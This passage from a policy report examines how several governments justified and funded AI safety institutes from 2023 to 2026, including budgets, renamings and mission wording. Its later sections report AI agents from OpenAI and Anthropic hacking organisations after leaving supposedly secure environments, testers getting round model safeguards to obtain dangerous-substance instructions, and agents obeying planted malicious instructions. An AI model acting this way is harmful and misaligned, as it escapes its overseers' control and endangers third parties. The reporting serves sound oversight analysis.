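NIST was right not to make that calculation. The figure is in its general description of its laboratories, near a passage on its atomic clocks, which help to run mobile phones, satellite navigation and the power grid. Economists can study the benefits of such work by asking its users what they would have done without it. The main benefit of testing AI for dangerous capabilities would be to prevent harm, and economists can't survey the people who avoided it.

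Returns can also vary widely around an average. Suppose four projects cost $1 million each and return $2 million, $3 million, $5 million and $178 million. The average return is 47 to 1, but three of the four return no more than 5 to 1. Someone deciding whether to fund a fifth project would need to know whether it resembled the big success, and in 2024 nobody knew that about the institute. The projects that economists had studied may also have been unusually successful, because agencies have more reason to commission studies of projects that went well.

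Even for NIST's established work, the average doesn't show what an extra dollar would achieve, since the first atomic clock, for example, is worth far more than the tenth. This may favour the institute, because the government had done so little testing of frontier models that the first few tests could have been especially valuable. But NIST would have had to make that argument about AI separately.

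NIST also wrote that the $47 came "annually". A benefit-to-cost ratio normally compares a project's total lifetime benefits with its total costs, so a reader who took "annually" literally could overestimate the return several times over.

### How Congress answered

In April 2024 a coalition of outside organisations wrote to Congress in support of the request, and Locascio appeared before the House science committee the next month. The Senate's appropriations committee then backed NIST's full request for fiscal 2025, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

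ARI later organised another letter supporting NIST's budget, with about two dozen signers, including AI companies. The companies had their own reasons to like NIST, which could give them standards and expert testing but couldn't fine them or stop a release. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the institute would reduce risk, though it suggests they expected to cooperate with it.

The AI request also competed with more urgent repairs. In the same budget, NIST asked for $178 million to modernise its radiation physics building, almost four times the increase it requested for AI. Szakal explained that laboratories in that building help ensure the accuracy of every mammogram in the country. NIST could justify this spending by pointing to a service that people already used and that would get worse without the money.

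Congress granted neither. In March 2025 it passed a full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 instead of an ordinary spending bill. Such a resolution mostly keeps spending at the previous year's level, and NIST's research budget stayed at $857 million.

It is hard to say whether NIST's case failed. A Senate committee accepted it, though as part of a budget for the whole agency. The increase then disappeared because Congress couldn't agree on spending in general, and its members never had to vote on whether testing AI was worth the money.

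### Fiscal 2026 and 2027

The Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million for fiscal 2026. MeriTalk reported that the administration accused the agency of having funded teaching materials for "a radical climate agenda", and that a House panel rejected the cut and proposed an increase.

In January 2026 Congress agreed on $1.85 billion for NIST, up from $1.16 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*, gave the purpose as American leadership in fields such as quantum science and AI. But most of the increase was money that passes through NIST to local projects chosen by members of Congress. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put that money at $663 million. Without it, NIST's total rose by only about 2%, and its research budget fell slightly.

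| Fiscal year | NIST's research budget | Money for the institute, later the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $890m | None, because it didn't exist |
| 2024 | $857m | Up to $10m, from existing funds |
| 2025 | $857m | No increase |
| 2026 | $844m | Up to $10m |
| 2027 (president's request) | $729m | $28m |

In the statement that accompanied the 2026 act, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's research on AI and its measurement. The next part, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, allows up to $10 million for expanding this work through the centre. Congress therefore guaranteed no minimum for the part of the work that tests frontier models.

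Gates and Szakal show that for fiscal 2027 the administration asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million while shrinking the rest of NIST's research. This is better evidence of what the administration wanted than an increase within a growing budget would have been, because it required deeper cuts elsewhere.

The reasons had changed too. NIST officials said the money would speed up innovation and help America to dominate foreign competitors. The centre would test commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, study Chinese models and assess how fast AI was progressing. The officials didn't mention loss of control, or bias, which had been part of the 2024 case. But the institute had planned much of the same testing under Biden, so the new administration had kept more of the case for being able to measure AI than of the worries that first accompanied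 it.

Outsiders thought even $28 million was too little. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the centre needed at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it, and noted that this was about the price of one F-35 fighter. The estimate is useful because it starts from a list of tasks. The comparison with a fighter shows only that the country could afford the money, as it could for almost any programme of this size.

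The centre's budget for 2026 was about $15 million, including a share of a loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The UK institute had almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. Transformer also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's publications about their latest models both listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none that the American centre had found.

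That comparison is more informative than a count of benchmarks because it concerns flaws that companies considered worth reporting. The centre may have found other flaws and reported them privately, and in June the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments. More money might not be enough. Transformer reports that the centre played only a small part when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's models that year, although it seems to have tested one of them days earlier.

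Some members of Congress wanted to give the centre a firmer legal basis. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre would evaluate risks to national and economic security, and companies' cooperation would remain voluntary, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

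The bill would authorise up to $20 million for the centre, but Congress would still have to approve the money in a separate vote. Transformer reports that some members wanted a figure closer to the $100 million in an earlier draft bill, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a limit set by the appropriations committee. The House's limit was lower than the sum the administration had requested, and neither figure came with a public estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

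That autumn, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supported AI research at NIST as a way to improve American competitiveness. But Congress hadn't agreed on a budget by early December. NIST was operating under another continuing resolution, due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Three years after the Commerce Department announced the institute, Congress had still not passed a law establishing it or set aside more than $10 million for it in any year.

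## Canada, Japan, Korea, Singapore, France and the EU

The EU and Japan set up bodies to test AI early in 2024, before NIST had sent Congress its request for the US institute. Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed later that year, and France in January 2025. All six could argue that other governments were already doing this, which Britain couldn't in 2023. Most relied on that argument more than on evidence of danger.

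### Canada's growth budget

Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced Canada's institute on 7 April 2024 as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. The official announcement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024) listed it fifth of six measures, after computing power, start-ups, help for small businesses and retraining for workers. The institute would get C$50 million over five years, about 2% of the package and the same sum as retraining. In the accompanying speech, *Securing Canada's AI advantage* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024), Trudeau acknowledged "many fears with regard to AI around the world" but didn't say what people feared or whether they were right.

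The Government of Canada's *Budget 2024* includes the AI safety institute in a chapter on economic growth. To support the industrial measures, ministers wrote that Canada had over 140,000 people working in AI, and that its AI firms filed patents at three times the average G7 rate and attracted nearly a third of the country's venture capital. They justified the institute only by saying it would help Canada understand and protect itself against the risks of advanced AI, and gave no figures or examples for those risks. The budget bill became law on 20 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Budget approval for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

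The government said slightly more about risk when it opened the institute inside the industry department on 12 November. In the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), ministers wrote that experts were highlighting the possible misuse of AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and election interference. They didn't name those experts or cite any studies, though they quoted Yoshua Bengio, who said that rapid progress made substantial investment in safety research essential. They didn't mention the international scientific report that Bengio had led, although its interim edition had come out six months earlier. CTV News' *Federal government launching research institute for AI safety* reported that experts had warned of an existential risk, but the government's release didn't mention that warning.

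Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing from the same month for the minister to use in Parliament, supports the department's case by citing the Bletchley Declaration, the discussions at the Seoul summit and the priorities of Canada's closest allies. The department relied on a declaration that Canada had signed, although a Canadian scientist had just led a review of the research.

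By September 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada had prepared an answer to the question of why the government had created the institute. Its *Question Period Note* (2025) suggests replying that AI's power "can surface questions about risk and safety", and that safety is critical to public trust. By then the institute had started 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous agents, and had joined the UK institute in a C$1 million partnership on making AI follow human intentions.

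Canada's C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year, roughly a twelfth of the UK institute's budget for 2025–26. Even a sum that small needs some evidence to justify it, and Canada could easily have provided more evidence than it did.

### Japan and the interest of other countries

Japan founded its institute on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already worked on computer security and digital skills. In *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the economy ministry (METI) gave one reason, "growing international interests" in AI safety, and named no risk. The institute would study how to evaluate AI and what the standards should be, and would work with its British and American counterparts.

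Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party had made the same argument two months earlier. Its urgent proposal, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), warned that other countries were already looking beyond rule-making, citing the UK summit, the British and American institutes, security guidelines from agencies in 18 countries and Biden's executive order. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the Japanese institute the same month.

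Japan had its own reason, the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort begun under Japan's presidency in May 2023 to agree principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. A government that persuades others to adopt a code has reason to check whether companies follow it, and that requires tests. Kishida came close to saying so in his message to the Seoul summit, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan as *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言（ビデオメッセージ）* (2024). He said that deeper international discussion of AI safety was essential for getting companies to carry out the code. The only risk he named was disinformation.

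The Japan AI Safety Institute has since put more weight on the Hiroshima process as a reason for its founding. A timeline in its *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) lists both the Hiroshima process and the UK summit as background, and the institute still credited both in August 2025 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). In the heading of the July 2026 edition of its introductory slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), it credits only the Hiroshima process.

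Research on the risks came after the decision. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) lists three surveys of threats that it and its host agency published between May and December 2024. Two were about the United States. According to the report, the institute had about 30 staff, some part-time, and answered to ten ministries and agencies and five other public bodies. The institute found this structure slow, and restrictions on civil servants' terms of employment made it hard to recruit.

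Later budget plans justify the funding in more economic terms. Japan's Cabinet Office describes money that goes through the economy ministry (METI) to the institute for guides, tools and benchmarks, with the aim of increasing private investment in AI. METI's *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (January 2026), a plan for safety work on robots, describes reducing concern about AI's risks as a precondition for investment. Good tests may well reduce both the concern and the risk, but concern can also fall while the risk stays the same. A government that measures success by investment could therefore judge an institute successful even if it had not made anyone safer.

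### Korea, Singapore and France

South Korea announced its institute in May 2024, when it hosted the Seoul summit. At a press briefing there, Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, said the country could not ignore its anxiety about the risks of AI, and that the institute would be part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory (Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*). That October the government presented its plans for the institute while considering a tax credit for investment in cloud computing (Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*). The institute opened on 27 November. The official release, *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea’s AI Research Hub* (2024), starts its explanation with the Seoul summit, where leaders had stressed the importance of such institutes.

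Korea was more specific than Japan about the dangers. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported that Korea's safety institute would deal with risks from AI's technical limitations, misuse and loss of control. Yoo, Noh and colleagues at the government's software policy institute had made a fuller case, citing deepfakes, cyberattacks and experts' warnings of a threat to human existence before discussing the safety institutes in Britain, America and Japan.

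Korea had the kind of domestic data on deepfakes that every other case lacked. Police recorded 297 sexual deepfake crimes in the first seven months of 2024, compared with 180 in all of 2023. These figures would have been good evidence for spending on detection and policing, but they are little help in judging the risk of losing control of AI, which the institute was also supposed to study.

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's first director, also had a commercial reason. He wanted Korean AI companies to face no obstacles when they expanded abroad, so he hoped the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, and that it would be compatible with the EU's, Asia Business Daily reported. The Assembly passed the act a month later, and it took effect in January 2026, giving the institute a legal basis.

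Singapore took the cheapest route by using an existing centre. On 22 May 2024, the day after leaders in Seoul agreed to cooperate on safety research, the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute (NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024)). The centre dated from June 2022, when two public bodies provided S$50 million for research on "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse data without exposing private information (CIO World Asia's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022)). This funding preceded ChatGPT, so fear of frontier models can't have been the reason for it.

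The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* states that the institute aims to help fill gaps in global safety research, which has to keep up with AI's capabilities and risks. This is again the argument from measurement. It is easier to accept when a government reuses an existing centre, but researchers who test chatbots still have less time to work on privacy.

France also built its institute from existing organisations. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before Paris hosted the next AI summit. InDiplomacy (2025) quotes her as saying that it would help people to understand the models, build trust and use AI with confidence. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing together existing bodies. The four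 members are LNE, the national measurement laboratory; the cybersecurity agency; the computer science institute Inria; and PEReN, a government team that analyses online platforms (LNE, 2025). France 2030, a public investment programme, supports the institute. LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, so France could claim experience, though mostly with narrower technology such as image processing and robotics.

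The case for a French institute also drew on comparisons with other countries. *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*, a proposal from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, argued that France was late because other leading countries had already announced institutes. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) then called INESIA, the French institute, a first in Europe, although the UK institute was over a year older.

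In a report available from Vie publique, France's national audit court found that the government had launched the 2023–2025 phase of its AI strategy, worth €1.1 billion, without a prior evaluation. The criticism concerned a programme to spread AI through the economy, but it suggests that safety bodies weren't the only AI projects that governments funded before working out the benefits.

### The EU's office and its law

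The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office on 24 January 2024 to help enforce the AI Act, which was then close to adoption. The preamble to the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) mentions the benefits of AI first, then possible harm to public interests and fundamental rights. Summaries of the decision show that some of the office's work is close to that of the institutes. gdpr.blog.hu's *European AI Office* (2024) lists understanding AI's capabilities and trends among the reasons for the office, and the European Audiovisual Observatory lists tasks such as building evaluation tools and detecting unforeseen risks.

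The difference is that the office's duties come from a law. Baker McKenzie's *Europe* (2024) notes that it was to develop tests particularly for very large models with systemic risks. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
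- It can spread at scale to the products and services that people build on the models.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks, and the office can evaluate the model itself. Officials can use this threshold to choose which models to examine even if they have no incident data. The threshold doesn't measure how likely harm is, and a smaller model can be dangerous if its developers train it well.

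Because the EU created these powers through legislation, the case for them went through a process that the other five governments didn't face. The Commission published an impact assessment with its first draft in April 2021, setting out the options and their costs. That draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Governments and members of the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared, so the assessment doesn't cover the part of the law that most resembles an AI safety institute's work.

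The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models were properly debated. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments had domestic companies to protect, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and they had a serious point about burdening firms with rules based on uncertain risks. The final law kept binding duties but lets companies use a code of practice to show that they comply. Ministers in Canada and Japan did not have to defend their institutes against opponents with this much at stake.

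The AI Office's funding was less settled than its legal basis. The Commission planned to hire about 100 people and pay for them by rearranging an existing budget for digital projects. National governments questioned this plan, according to meeting minutes reported in Kroet (2024), *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. About a year later Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the office had only around 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, and needed more than 200. His figure is open to dispute, but it can be checked against a list of legal duties, whereas Canada had no such list for judging whether C$50 million was enough.

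### How the six cases compare

| Body | Main reason given | Evidence cited | Money | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Nov 2024 | Understanding risks and building trust | Unnamed experts, Bletchley Declaration | New: C$50m over five years | Budget act, but no law of its own |
| Japan, Feb 2024 | International interest in AI safety | UK summit, G7 process, institutes abroad | Existing agency, with later project money | None of its own |
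| Korea, Nov 2024 | Managing AI risks and cooperating with other countries | Seoul summit, general categories of risk | New unit in a state laboratory | None at first, then the AI Basic Act |
| Singapore, May 2024 | Filling gaps in safety research | AI's changing capabilities, in general terms | Redirected: a centre that received S$50m in 2022 | Government designation |
| France, Jan 2025 | Trust in AI | Little beyond the need to understand models | Mostly existing bodies, with France 2030 support | None of its own |
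| EU, Jan 2024 | Enforcing the AI Act | Possible harm to public interests and rights | Redirected from a digital budget | Commission decision, then the AI Act |

These governments cited hardly any domestic evidence. In one way that is reasonable, because people in Ottawa and Tokyo use the same few models as people in London. If British testers find that a model helps novices plan a biological attack, Canada doesn't need to repeat the experiment to have reason for concern.

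But Japan and Canada mostly cited other governments' decisions, not their findings. A decision is weaker evidence, because a government may have acted for prestige, to help its industry, or because its neighbours did. If Japan acts because Britain and America have, and Korea because all three have, a finance minister elsewhere who counts four governments is counting at most two that looked into the matter separately. The overlapping expert warnings of 2023 had the same problem.

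Smaller countries still had some reason to defer to Britain. UK officials had drawn on intelligence assessments, and the UK institute had access to models before release. A government with neither advantage could reasonably treat British concern as a sign of real risks. These governments would have been more convincing if they had said so openly and cited the British risk papers, including the doubts expressed in them.

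The other common reason for funding the institutes, especially in Canada and France, was to build public trust in AI. This reason doesn't depend on a catastrophe being likely, since people may avoid a useful product that they wrongly fear. To justify the spending, ministers would need to show that worries about safety were keeping people from using AI and that a testing body would reassure them. Canada's ministers offered no survey on either point.

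### Whether a network is a reason in itself

On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government described it as a commitment to work towards an international network of publicly backed institutions like its own. The network first met in San Francisco that November, and Canadian and Korean ministers mentioned it when they opened their institutes.

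The Seoul statement cannot have been the original reason in three of the six cases, because the EU had already created its office in January, Japan had created its institute in February, and Canada had budgeted for one in April. Cooperation also began before the statement. The Atlantic Council (2024) notes that the EU and the US agreed in April to develop evaluation tools together.

A country did not need an institute to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, leaders supported one another's efforts to create or expand institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". The network's founding statement (2024) includes "government mandated offices" as members alongside institutes. France joined two months before it announced INESIA, and Australia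 joined a year before it announced an institute. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Italy and Germany signed the Seoul statement but were not among the network's first members, while Kenya joined without having signed.

A network can make an institute better value, though. Suppose a joint test costs C$2 million and the results are worth C$500,000 to each of ten members. No government would pay for the test alone, but if they split the cost, each pays C$200,000 for a net gain of C$300,000. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommends concentrating on work that members do better together than separately. But if the test has a negligible chance of finding a real danger, it isn't worth funding even when ten countries share the cost.

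Each government in this example would benefit even more if the other nine paid and published the results. An institute is one way for a country to show that it is contributing, and others may refuse to share sensitive findings with one that doesn't contribute. But as more members test the same models, each new institute adds less, unless it can do something the others can't.

Testing in other languages is the clearest example of such a contribution. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, and testers in London may not notice. Singapore and Japan led the network's early work on testing in several languages, and Canada later contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The need for this testing is a good reason for several countries to have testers, but only if the failures they look for matter.

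The commercial reason Kim gave in Korea depends less on AI being dangerous. If foreign regulators require safety tests, Korean exporters benefit when their government helps write the standards and those regulators accept its tests. Japan's institute did similar work when it matched the terms in the country's AI guidelines with those in NIST's. Such work would be worth paying for even if AI were harmless, as long as other governments kept regulating it. But it could justify only an office of standards experts and negotiators, not a laboratory that tests whether models can help someone build a weapon.

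## From catastrophic risk to national security and competitiveness

By the start of 2025, governments including Canada's and Japan's had justified their institutes partly by pointing to the British and American ones. Over the next five months, the British and American institutes both got new names and new official purposes, but they continued to test models for much the same dangerous abilities.

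### The British renaming

The technology secretary announced the new name in Munich and explained it ten days later in a letter to the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, naming chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing.

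Citing fraud and child abuse let ministers point to actual victims, which they had been unable to do in 2023. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found almost 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of children on a single forum in one month of 2023. But the institute's main work was poorly suited to these crimes. Offenders mostly made the images with free software on their own computers, so testing a company's chatbot before release would not have stopped them. Kyle partly addressed this problem by telling the institute to test open models as well as closed ones.

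The institute's remit no longer covered bias or freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with these issues in other ways, including a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government had launched that scheme in 2023 with up to £400,000, less than 1% of what the institute would get in 2025–26. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that harms the previous government had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute might now go unaddressed.

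Focusing on weapons rather than bias is awkward to defend on the evidence, because biased decisions were among the best documented harms from AI. A decent argument for it is that tests for weapons, unlike tests for bias, need secret knowledge, so a small state body should perhaps stick to weapons. Kyle instead wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but he cited no survey.

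The AI Security Institute changed less than its new name suggests. Kyle kept loss of control in its remit, citing Bengio's report from the previous month, and wrote that the country must not ignore risks from the models themselves. In October 2026 the institute's home page still featured a large study of how chatbots persuade people, which has more to do with democracy than with weapons.

### The American recasting

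President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, then signed another that made it national policy to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

Vice-President JD Vance took this message to the Paris summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also told governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, since the rules might mainly protect the company. Yann LeCun had made the same complaint in 2023. Vance added that he was not dismissing all concerns about safety.

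In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he gave the centre a largely national security role. It would test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, study foreign adversaries' AI systems, and resist what he considered burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

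In July, the White House set out the wider programme in *America's AI Action Plan*, which proposed more than 90 actions. It wanted the centre to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks. It also wanted Chinese models tested for security flaws and for agreement with the Communist Party's positions. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks.

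The plan also backed research on AI control and on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output. The White House's reason was that armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. People who fear losing control of AI would want to fund much of the same research.

The centre published its first major study of a foreign developer that September. It found that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick used the study to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

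Those figures are useful to anyone choosing a model, and outsiders could repeat some of the tests. But a centre with a mission to promote American industry has a reason to look harder for faults in foreign competitors' models. Its findings would be more credible if it had published an equally thorough study of an American model's failings.

### How the wording changed

The table compares the mission statement each government wrote when it announced its institute in November 2023 with later wording, taken from the British institute's website in October 2026 and from Lutnick's statement of June 2025.

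| | Founding aim | Later aim |
|---|---|---|
| UK: overall goal | "Minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" | Help to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial" |
| UK: what to understand | The risks of advanced AI | Its "capabilities and impacts" |
| UK: use of the knowledge | Enable governance of AI | Enable governance, and develop and test ways to reduce risks |
| US: standards | Safety, security and testing | Mainly security |
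| US: risks to evaluate | "Emerging" risks, along with known impacts | "Demonstrable" risks to national security |
| US: AI-generated content | Standards for proving where it came from | Not mentioned |
| US: abroad | Work with allies | Also resist foreign regulation and seek dominance of standards |

The British wording barely changed. It still includes "safe" almost two years after "safety" was dropped from the institute's name, and a reader who saw only the two statements might not guess that ministers had changed the institute's focus.

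The American change from "emerging" to "demonstrable" matters more, because somebody has to look for a risk before anyone can demonstrate it. In 2023 nobody had shown that a model could give a novice real help with a virus, and an institute limited to demonstrated risks might not have run the experiment that tested this. The new word sounds like a demand for better evidence, which would be a reasonable response to critics who thought the 2023 warnings too speculative. But Lutnick's examples were weapons and cybersecurity, so in practice the word mostly excluded loss of control.

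### New evidence or new politics

As evidence, Kyle cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. The institute's own tests and the International AI Safety Report support his claim. In the report, the evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons had improved faster than the evidence on anything else. This is a good reason to put more effort into the risks from weapons and hacking, but it is no reason to stop working on bias, because improvements in AI hacking don't make loan decisions any fairer.

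The timing suggests that politics explains the rest. Kyle spoke in Munich three days after Vance spoke in Paris. On the day of Vance's speech, Britain joined the US in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Britain complained, among other things, that the declaration didn't deal adequately with national security. Ministers also wanted a trade and technology agreement with Washington. This doesn't prove that they renamed the institute to please the White House, and a Labour government trying to revive the economy had its own reasons to sound less worried about AI.

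The reasons for the change are easier to identify in the US. Trump changed the policy within days of taking office, far too soon for new test results to explain it. His administration mainly complained about censorship and burdensome rules, neither of which the institute had measured.

Even if ministers choose the word "security" because it is popular in Washington, they may still be right that a testing body does the most good in security.

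### What the new reasons have to prove

A case based on security has one big advantage over the 2023 case because attackers exist. Police and intelligence agencies know who some of them are and can find out what these attackers want. Institutes can measure how much a model would help an attacker, but the size of the threat depends just as much on how often people attempt attacks.

Suppose a test finds that a model raises an amateur's chance of carrying out a certain attack from 1% to 3%. With that same result, the model would add, on average, one successful attack every 500 years if one amateur tried every decade, but one every five years if ten tried every year.

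Only the agencies can supply the missing number, or even a rough idea of it. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, described in October 2026 rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, methods of attack and biological weapons. This is only a hint, because he described interest rather than attempts, and the public can't check how serious that interest was. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, could examine such evidence and would judge this part of the case better than the committees that have asked most of the questions.

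National security is a much weaker reason for studying loss of control, because there is no adversary to monitor and intelligence agencies have no special knowledge of whether a future model will obey its developers. Evidence on that question has to come from laboratories and from incidents.

Claims about competitiveness are easier to check because governments already measure sales, investment and the number of firms using AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will spread through the economy only if people trust it. It cites OECD estimates implying up to £38 billion in additional output a year. Losing 1% of that to distrust would cost Britain £380 million a year, more than six times the institute's planned budget.

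That ratio is impressive, but it depends on the same two untested assumptions as Canada's case: that safety worries are holding people back, and that a testing body would reassure them. The institute might even reduce trust, at least for a while, by finding so many faults.

MPs also hoped that Britain could export AI assurance, meaning services that test and certify AI systems. Export figures would eventually show whether it had. American dominance is just as measurable. The committee expects Chinese open-weight models to spread faster around the world because they are cheap and easy to access, which would be a setback by Washington's own standard. It would be unfair to blame a small centre at NIST for that, or to credit it if American models won.

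### How incidents entered the case in 2026

By June 2026, ministers were defending the UK institute almost entirely on security grounds. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. The US government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from foreign users, with less than 90 minutes' notice, according to one peer.

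Another peer said the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards, including one that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. He wanted a law allowing the institute to delay a launch. The minister replied that the government had used the results to advise companies and regulators on their defences. That is a fair answer on hacking, since a hospital can update its software, but it is less reassuring on dangerous substances, because a hospital can't do much in advance to protect against them.

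OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, and *AISN #79* reported that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure internal environment (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The institute had reported a case of its own by 7 September, when Narayan, the AI minister, made his statement to the Commons.

In 2023 the government had called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical, and it had only laboratory results to go on. Now it had cases with real victims. People discovered and stopped these small losses of control, so we still don't know how often a small one would grow into a large one. If agents cause ten incidents a year and one in a thousand becomes a catastrophe, we should expect one catastrophe a century. If one in a hundred thousand does, we should expect one every 10,000 years. The recorded cases help us estimate how often incidents happen, but they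 tell us very little about what fraction would become catastrophes.

The agents didn't stay inside the tests. Developers were responsible for keeping them there, even if they were deliberately pushing the agents hard.

Narayan (2026) made a fuller case on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, comparing the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate began with four people for thousands of mills.

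The comparison with the mill inspectors is a good argument for expert staff, and the institute's hundred or so technical experts seem like plenty next to four inspectors. But the inspectors could enter a mill and punish its owner. The institute has no such powers, so the comparison supports giving it legal powers more than giving it money. Another difference is that anyone who walked into a mill could see the harm.

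Narayan also said that the government took recent warnings from AI companies and their employees "extremely seriously", much as Sunak had in 2023. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, picked out a less familiar theme, that frontier AI is a matter of national security and "also a question of democratic power". The worry about democratic power concerns who controls AI, which an institute that tests models can't do much about.

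### Whether the money followed the incidents

On 24 October, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute, a 50% increase on the £240 million planned for the four years to 2030. If ministers spread the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the yearly budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

| Security measure in the October package | Sum |
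|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a £100m AI laboratory | £165m |
| AI Security Institute | £120m |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m |

A year earlier officials had planned a flat budget, and the increase came about three months after the first hacks. This timing suggests that the incidents led to the increase, but doesn't prove it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* implied a similar link by presenting the funding in the context of security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

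The Treasury instead argued that the economic opportunities from AI depend on infrastructure, public services and businesses that can withstand new threats. Kyle had made the same argument in 2025, when the sums were smaller. The largest item was biosecurity, although the summer's incidents involved hacking. Ministers may have had other evidence for the biosecurity spending. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention reports of terrorists trying to turn language models into weapons.

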